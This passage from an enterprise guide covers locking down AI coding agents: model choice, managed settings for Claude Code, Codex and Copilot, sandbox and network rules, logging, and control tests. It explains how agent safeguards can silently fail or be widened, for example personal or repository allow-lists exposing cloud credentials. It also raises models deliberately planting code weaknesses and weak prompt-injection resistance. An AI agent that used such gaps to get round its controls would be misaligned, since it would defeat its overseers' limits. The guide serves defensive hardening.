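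A company that wants to avoid Chinese models has to ask its tool vendors which models they use, because a menu that shows only the vendor's own product names doesn't identify the underlying models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, among the report's examples of firms deploying Chinese models.

A model's country of origin doesn't determine where a company's code goes. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, so its prompts needn't reach Alibaba. The committees say that US hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. If a developer uses a Chinese company's own API, the code goes to that company. Choosing an American model doesn't protect the code if the developer reaches the model through an unknown host.

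Running a Chinese model at home doesn't settle the chairs' concern about hidden behaviour. An egress proxy can block unexpected connections, such as attempts by agents using Qwen3.8 to reach Alibaba addresses, but it can't detect a weakness that the model deliberately writes into a program. That problem is much harder and calls for careful code review. The chairs' warning is reasonable here, though a company would find it just as hard to prove that an American model was free of such behaviour.

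A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to how well it resists prompt injection. In PromptArmor's test, the American open-weight model Beam 1.0 did worse than both Kimi models, and the American closed model Grok 4.5 did worst of all. A company may still have good reasons to exclude Chinese models, such as a government customer that forbids them or the risk that a future law will require their removal. It should state its reasons in its policy, because a ban on Chinese models doesn't by itself keep code private.

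### Comparing the three policies

| | One central model | Short approved list | Free choice with own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong if the model suits the work, but never best at everything | Developers can match the model to the task | Immediate access to new models, and to poor ones |
| Injection resistance | The company can test one setup thoroughly | Testing work grows with each model and host | Unknown, and as weak as the worst model in use |
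| Retention terms | One contract covers everyone | One contract to check per provider | Terms vary with each developer's account |
| Audit | One set of records | A gateway can combine the records | Records belong to individual accounts |
| Cost | Volume discounts, but easy tasks may use an expensive model | Cheap models can do easily checked work | No overall budget, and developers may pay or claim expenses |
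| Dependence on one supplier | High | Low, if the list includes different suppliers | Low for the company, though each developer may rely on one |

For most organisations, the best policy is to let users choose from a short list of approved models. Two or three models provide most of the benefit of choice, and a team can test that many. The list should include a strong default and a replacement from a different supplier, since two models from one company can become unavailable at the same time. If the organisation has code that no outside company may process, it also needs a model it can host itself.

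Teams need to use the replacement model regularly, for example by running a small share of their ordinary tasks on it each month, to find broken instructions or expired credentials before the default model fails. For confidential projects, the replacement must meet the same retention terms as the default. If it doesn't, the agent should stop when the default fails.

A company can let developers choose among approved models without personal keys by putting all the models behind its gateway and giving each developer a company login. This keeps the contracts and records in one place. If a developer wants a model that isn't approved, the company can allow a trial on public code in a disposable virtual machine.

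A single model still makes sense for a small team that can do only one round of testing, provided it has chosen a replacement in advance. Letting users choose suits individuals and open-source projects, whose code is already public, though the agent still needs a sandbox.

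## Enforcing the settings and testing them

A developer can often turn off the sandbox by editing a settings file. To make its choices binding, an organisation needs to use managed settings and check that they work on every machine.

### Which setting applies

As of May 2026, Claude Code prioritizes settings in this order, highest first: managed settings, command-line arguments, the developer's local project settings, the project's shared settings and personal settings. If an administrator sets `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"`, nobody can skip approval prompts with a startup argument. A deny rule from any source blocks the action, regardless of that source's priority.

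Managed settings can come from device-management software, a file on the machine or Anthropic's servers. With `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` on, Claude Code won't start until it has fetched the latest settings from the server. This prevents it from starting with outdated settings, but a network fault can then stop everyone from using the agent.

**Codex.** OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (June 2026 copy) distinguishes requirements from managed defaults. A requirement limits the values a developer can choose. If it permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes and a developer selects `danger-full-access`, Codex uses a permitted mode and notifies the developer. A managed default only sets the starting value. The developer can change it, and the change lasts until the next launch. On Windows, the defaults file is in the developer's home folder and the developer can normally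 edit it, so important limits belong in the requirements.

Requirements can come from OpenAI's servers, macOS device management or a file on the machine. Codex merges them field by field in that order, and later sources only fill fields that earlier ones left empty. It doesn't merge requirements for different user groups. Suppose the payments group's requirements limit only the sandbox mode, and those for all engineers limit only the approval policy. If the payments group comes first, its members don't get the approval limit set for all engineers.

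Codex also starts without the server's requirements if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy. It fetches them only for people who sign in with ChatGPT on a Business or Enterprise plan. Administrators can put the essential requirements in `/etc/codex/requirements.toml`, or the equivalent Windows folder, as a fallback.

**GitHub Copilot.** GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) announced a managed settings file for Copilot's terminal tool and VS Code. GitHub (2026) extended it to the Copilot app and cloud agent on 27 July. The file can restrict plugins and stop users from turning off approval prompts. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, settings from device management come first, then those from GitHub's servers, a file on the machine and the user.

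In August, GitHub (2026) described team-level settings for any key that the enterprise marks as overridable. If a developer belongs to several teams, Copilot uses the least restrictive value for each key, so joining a second team can loosen the developer's limits.

A developer can also fall outside the policy because of how they sign in. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that people with licences from several organisations must select the right enterprise under "Usage billed to". In November, GitHub previewed access to Copilot's terminal tool through a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* explains that Microsoft 365 settings control model access and usage limits when developers use the tool this way.

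### When users can widen access

Claude Code combines some lists from all its settings files. Suppose an administrator hides the home folder from sandboxed commands with `denyRead`, but a developer adds `~/.aws` to `allowRead` in their personal settings. Let *D*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ be the paths that file *i* denies and allows. The two sandbox lists block a path *p* when:

*p* ∈ *D*₁ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ and *p* ∉ *A*₁ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ

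The developer's entry puts `~/.aws` in the combined allow-list, so commands can read the cloud credentials there. A repository's settings file can contain the same entry, so an attacker may be able to widen access once the developer trusts the folder.

Setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` to `true` makes Claude Code ignore `allowRead` entries from everyone except the administrator. `allowManagedDomainsOnly` does the same for permitted domains and blocks all others without prompting the user. Developers can still add their own deny rules.

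As a side effect, the read restriction disables the project setting that restores access to the project folder when `denyRead` blocks the home folder. The administrator has to allow a common location instead, such as `~/work`, which lets commands in one project read every other project there.

Anthropic's May list of managed-only settings has no equivalent for `allowWrite` or `excludedCommands`, so administrators should test whether a personal entry in either setting takes effect. Managed `Edit` deny rules can protect especially sensitive files, such as `~/.bashrc`, from both the file tools and sandboxed commands.

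Codex has a similar restriction for domains, `managed_allowed_domains_only`. For Copilot, the `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` setting can block MCP servers that a developer or project adds directly. It still permits MCP servers in plugins, so KBY Technologies recommends adding `strictKnownMarketplaces` to control where plugins come from. GitHub's *Copilot on web expands conversation controls* also mentions lists of permitted and forbidden MCP servers.

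### How OpenAI runs Codex

In May 2026, OpenAI published parts of its internal Codex configuration. Its requirements allow only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, so engineers can't turn the sandbox off for a whole session. The requirements also set the search and network limits described earlier.

Other choices, including the use of Auto-review, are in an ordinary configuration file. Commands can write anywhere under `~/development`. This is convenient for work that spans several repositories, but it means a mistake in one project can damage another.

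Codex stores login credentials in the operating system's keyring. Engineers must sign in through ChatGPT to OpenAI's enterprise workspace, so their work is subject to the workspace's controls and their activity appears in its compliance logs. OpenAI distributes requirements through its servers, macOS device management and local files, which lets it maintain a common baseline while testing different settings with particular teams.

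The account is a useful working example, but it includes no figures for blocked attacks, false alarms or time lost, and OpenAI sells Codex. A company with stricter duties to its customers should be especially careful about copying the logging settings.

### What to log and who should read it

An ordinary security log might show that Codex started a process or changed a file, but not what the developer asked it to do. OpenAI therefore collects Codex's own logs, which can include prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP use and network decisions. When security software on a laptop raises an alert, an AI triage agent examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to measure how often the network sandbox interrupts people.

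OpenAI sets `log_user_prompt` to `true` internally, but its documentation recommends `false` unless company policy explicitly allows storing prompts. Setting it to `true` would give a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) its own archive of prompts, as full gateway logs would. Even with prompt logging off, the logs may still contain source code or passwords from tool results.

For routine monitoring, a company can record the user, machine, time, model, tool, approval decision and any blocked network destination. The full command is useful after an incident, but it may contain a password, so only the security staff who investigate alerts should be able to read it. If they need prompts or tool output for an investigation, the company can temporarily turn on content logging for the affected account.

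In Copilot, setting `captureContent` to `false` keeps prompts and responses out of exported telemetry, and `lockCaptureContent` stops users from changing that setting. Copilot can also export prompts, responses and tool calls to Microsoft Agent 365, a management system for agents. KBY Technologies points out that GitHub doesn't say who in the customer's organisation should read them, and advises UK companies to involve their data-protection lead before turning on the export.

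### Limiting who gets an agent

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs updated its internal guidelines to reserve advanced coding tools, including Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools, for engineers, according to a 2 November Bloomberg report cited in KIberblick's *Goldman Sachs* (2026). KIberblick also cites Techstrong.ai's report that "strats", the quantitative developers who work between trading and technology, kept access.

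Goldman Sachs traders had used the tools to monitor client trades and create text and charts, and they had no internal replacement when the restriction became public. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) notes that the bank's technology chief had praised what traders were building with coding agents only months earlier. KIberblick finds the bank's explanation weak and thinks rules and training are more likely to be the underlying problem.

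A restriction like this reduces the number of machines to manage and the number of people who have to judge shell commands they may not understand. But engineers often have access to source code and production systems, so their agents still need strict limits. Staff outside engineering could still get some of the benefit by using an agent in a virtual machine that contains only approved data.

### A policy for 200 engineers

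Suppose an insurer has 200 engineers and holds medical claims protected by law. It chooses Claude Code as its main agent and Codex as its replacement.

| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Engineers with company-managed laptops | The company can install and check managed settings on these machines |
| Regulated records | None on laptops or in test databases | A leak of invented test data can't expose a patient |
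| Account | Claude Enterprise with ZDR, with logins limited to the company's organisation | A personal account would have different retention terms |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5, with Fable turned off | Fable requires data retention by default |
| Replacement | Codex's terminal and editor versions on ChatGPT Enterprise | They come from another supplier and have ZDR, unlike Codex cloud |
| Approvals | Auto mode, with bypass mode disabled | People miss dangerous commands when they see many prompts |
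| Command and file rules | Administrator's rules only | Developers can't add a broad rule such as `Bash(python:*)` |
| Sandbox | Required for every command | Scripts and packages can do harm that command rules miss |
| Network | Internal package mirror only | Commands can install packages but can't upload code to public sites |
| MCP servers and hooks | No MCP servers at first, and only approved hooks | Both run outside Claude Code's sandbox |
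| Vendor-hosted sessions | Off | They would copy whole repositories to the vendor's machines |
| Logs | Activity records for one year, without prompts or tool output | Investigators get a history without a second archive of source code |

The company's device-management software installs this Claude Code file:

```json
{
  "forceLoginMethod": "claudeai",
  "forceLoginOrgUUID": "<company-organisation-id>",
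  "cleanupPeriodDays": 7,
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [],
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "deny": [
      "Bash(echo policy-canary)",
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Bash(npm publish *)",
      "Read(//**/.env)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
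      "Edit(~/.bashrc)",
      "Edit(~/.zshrc)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/work"],
      "allowManagedReadPathsOnly": true
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["packages.example.com"],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
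  }
}
```

The `policy-canary` rule exists only for testing. Claude Code normally runs `echo` without asking, so a refusal shows that the managed deny rule is active.

Engineers fetch and push code themselves because the agent's commands can't reach the code host. Deployments run in a separate system that requires a person's approval. The seven-day cleanup period limits how long transcripts stay on each laptop. Because `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` also disables deny rules in project settings, a team that needs an extra restriction has to ask the administrator to add it.

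Some engineers will need exceptions, such as those who use Docker or have language tools installed under the home folder. On Windows, the company uses Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) and turns on `wslInheritsWindowsSettings`, so that Claude Code in WSL also reads the policy installed in Windows.

The replacement needs equivalent limits. The company installs these Codex requirements on each machine as well as on OpenAI's servers:

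```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["/**/*.env", "~/.ssh", "~/.aws"]

[experimental_network]
enabled = true
managed_allowed_domains_only = true
allowed_domains = ["packages.example.com"]

[mcp_servers]
```

The empty `mcp_servers` section disables all MCP servers. The network section limits destinations but doesn't turn network access on, so engineers still have to enable it for tasks that install packages. On Windows, Codex applies the managed `deny_read` list to its file tools but not to shell commands, so the insurer runs Codex there in WSL or a Linux virtual machine.

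### A test for each control

The tests should run in a disposable repository with no real secrets, under an ordinary engineer's account. The table gives the results the insurer should expect from Claude Code.

| Control | Test | Expected result | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden command | Ask the agent to run `echo policy-canary` | Claude Code reports that a rule denied it | The command prints the text |
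| Unreadable file | Put a random marker in `.env`, then try the file tool, `cat` and a Node script | All three attempts fail, and the marker appears nowhere in the transcript | The file tool and `cat` fail, but the script prints the marker |
| Blocked domain | Add `example.com` to a personal allow-list, then run `curl https://example.com` | The proxy refuses the request without a prompt | The page loads because Claude Code merged the personal entry |
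| Sandbox startup | Remove bubblewrap from a Linux test machine and start the agent | Claude Code stops with an error | Claude Code gives a warning and runs commands unconfined |
| Uploads | Capture traffic while the agent opens one marked file and leaves another unopened | Only the opened file's marker appears, in a request to the model | The traffic contains the unopened file, perhaps inside a compressed archive |
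| Retention | Check the organisation's ZDR status, then try a feature that ZDR should disable | The account shows ZDR, and the feature returns an error | The feature works normally and stores the conversation |
| Logs | Put a new marker in a prompt and another in a test's output, then search the log system | Neither marker appears | A marker appears in a tool result even though prompt logging is off |

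A refusal from the model doesn't prove that a control works. If the model decides not to open `.env`, for example, the test hasn't checked the file rule. The tester should look for an error from Claude Code or the operating system, or run a harmless script that tries to open the file and leave the file out of the prompt.

One control can also hide the failure of another. `git push` will fail under this policy even if its deny rule is missing, because the network policy blocks the code host. The `echo` test avoids this problem because the command needs no network or file access.

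For the traffic test, a firewall should block every route except the intercepting proxy. Otherwise, the agent could send data around the proxy, and the capture would not show it. The tester also has to unpack any archives before searching for markers, since compression changes the text. This test would reveal an upload like Grok Build's.

The retention test depends on where the model runs. On Amazon Bedrock, an administrator can query the account's retention mode, which should be `none`. The check must cover every project and region the company uses. A request for Fable 5.2 should also fail unless AWS has approved the customer for ZDR with that model.

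Copilot needs two extra tests. GitHub's content exclusions tell Copilot not to use certain files, and in September GitHub extended them to the Copilot app and terminal tool (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). The marker test should therefore cover the app, the terminal tool and the editor. GitHub's July documentation is also inconsistent about which options are blocked when an administrator disables bypass mode. The configuration guide lists `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all-paths` as blocked, but according to the reference page they still work. Trying each option on a test machine will show whether the installed version blocks it.

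### Malformed settings and later changes

A settings file can reach every laptop and still have no effect if a key is misspelled or in the wrong place. In GitHub's July documentation, for example, the configuration guide puts `model` at the top level of the file, but the reference page puts it inside `permissions`. An administrator who follows one page might put the key where the software doesn't read it.

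GitHub reportedly introduced a settings validator in September 2026 because malformed settings could go unenforced, but the changelog entry is hard to find. Administrators should check which keys and clients the validator covers before relying on it. A test on the laptop is still needed to show that the agent has loaded the file and blocks prohibited actions, because a validator can only find errors in the file.

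Testing a few laptops isn't enough. Suppose three of the insurer's 200 laptops never received the policy and someone tests ten at random. The chance of finding at least one of the three is:

1 − (190 × 189 × 188)/(200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.14

The company should therefore run the `echo` test automatically on every laptop and report any machine that prints the text or doesn't respond. The slower tests can run on one machine for each operating system and agent version.

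The tests also need repeating when a vendor changes its product. In August, GitHub (2026) announced it would combine Copilot's cloud agent and two chat products under a single policy. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* reports that, from October 22, GitHub planned to turn on features that administrators hadn't configured. Other defaults became stricter. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) says open-weight models and models requiring data retention are off by default, and GitHub (2026) confirmed in November that administrators must turn on Fable 5.2.

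A new feature can also change what an existing setting achieves. In July, GitHub said that disabling Copilot's bypass mode would ensure that a person reviewed each command, file access and web request. In October, GitHub (2026) released assisted permissions, which let a model approve requests it classifies as clearly safe. A company that needs a person to approve those actions must also check that assisted permissions are off.
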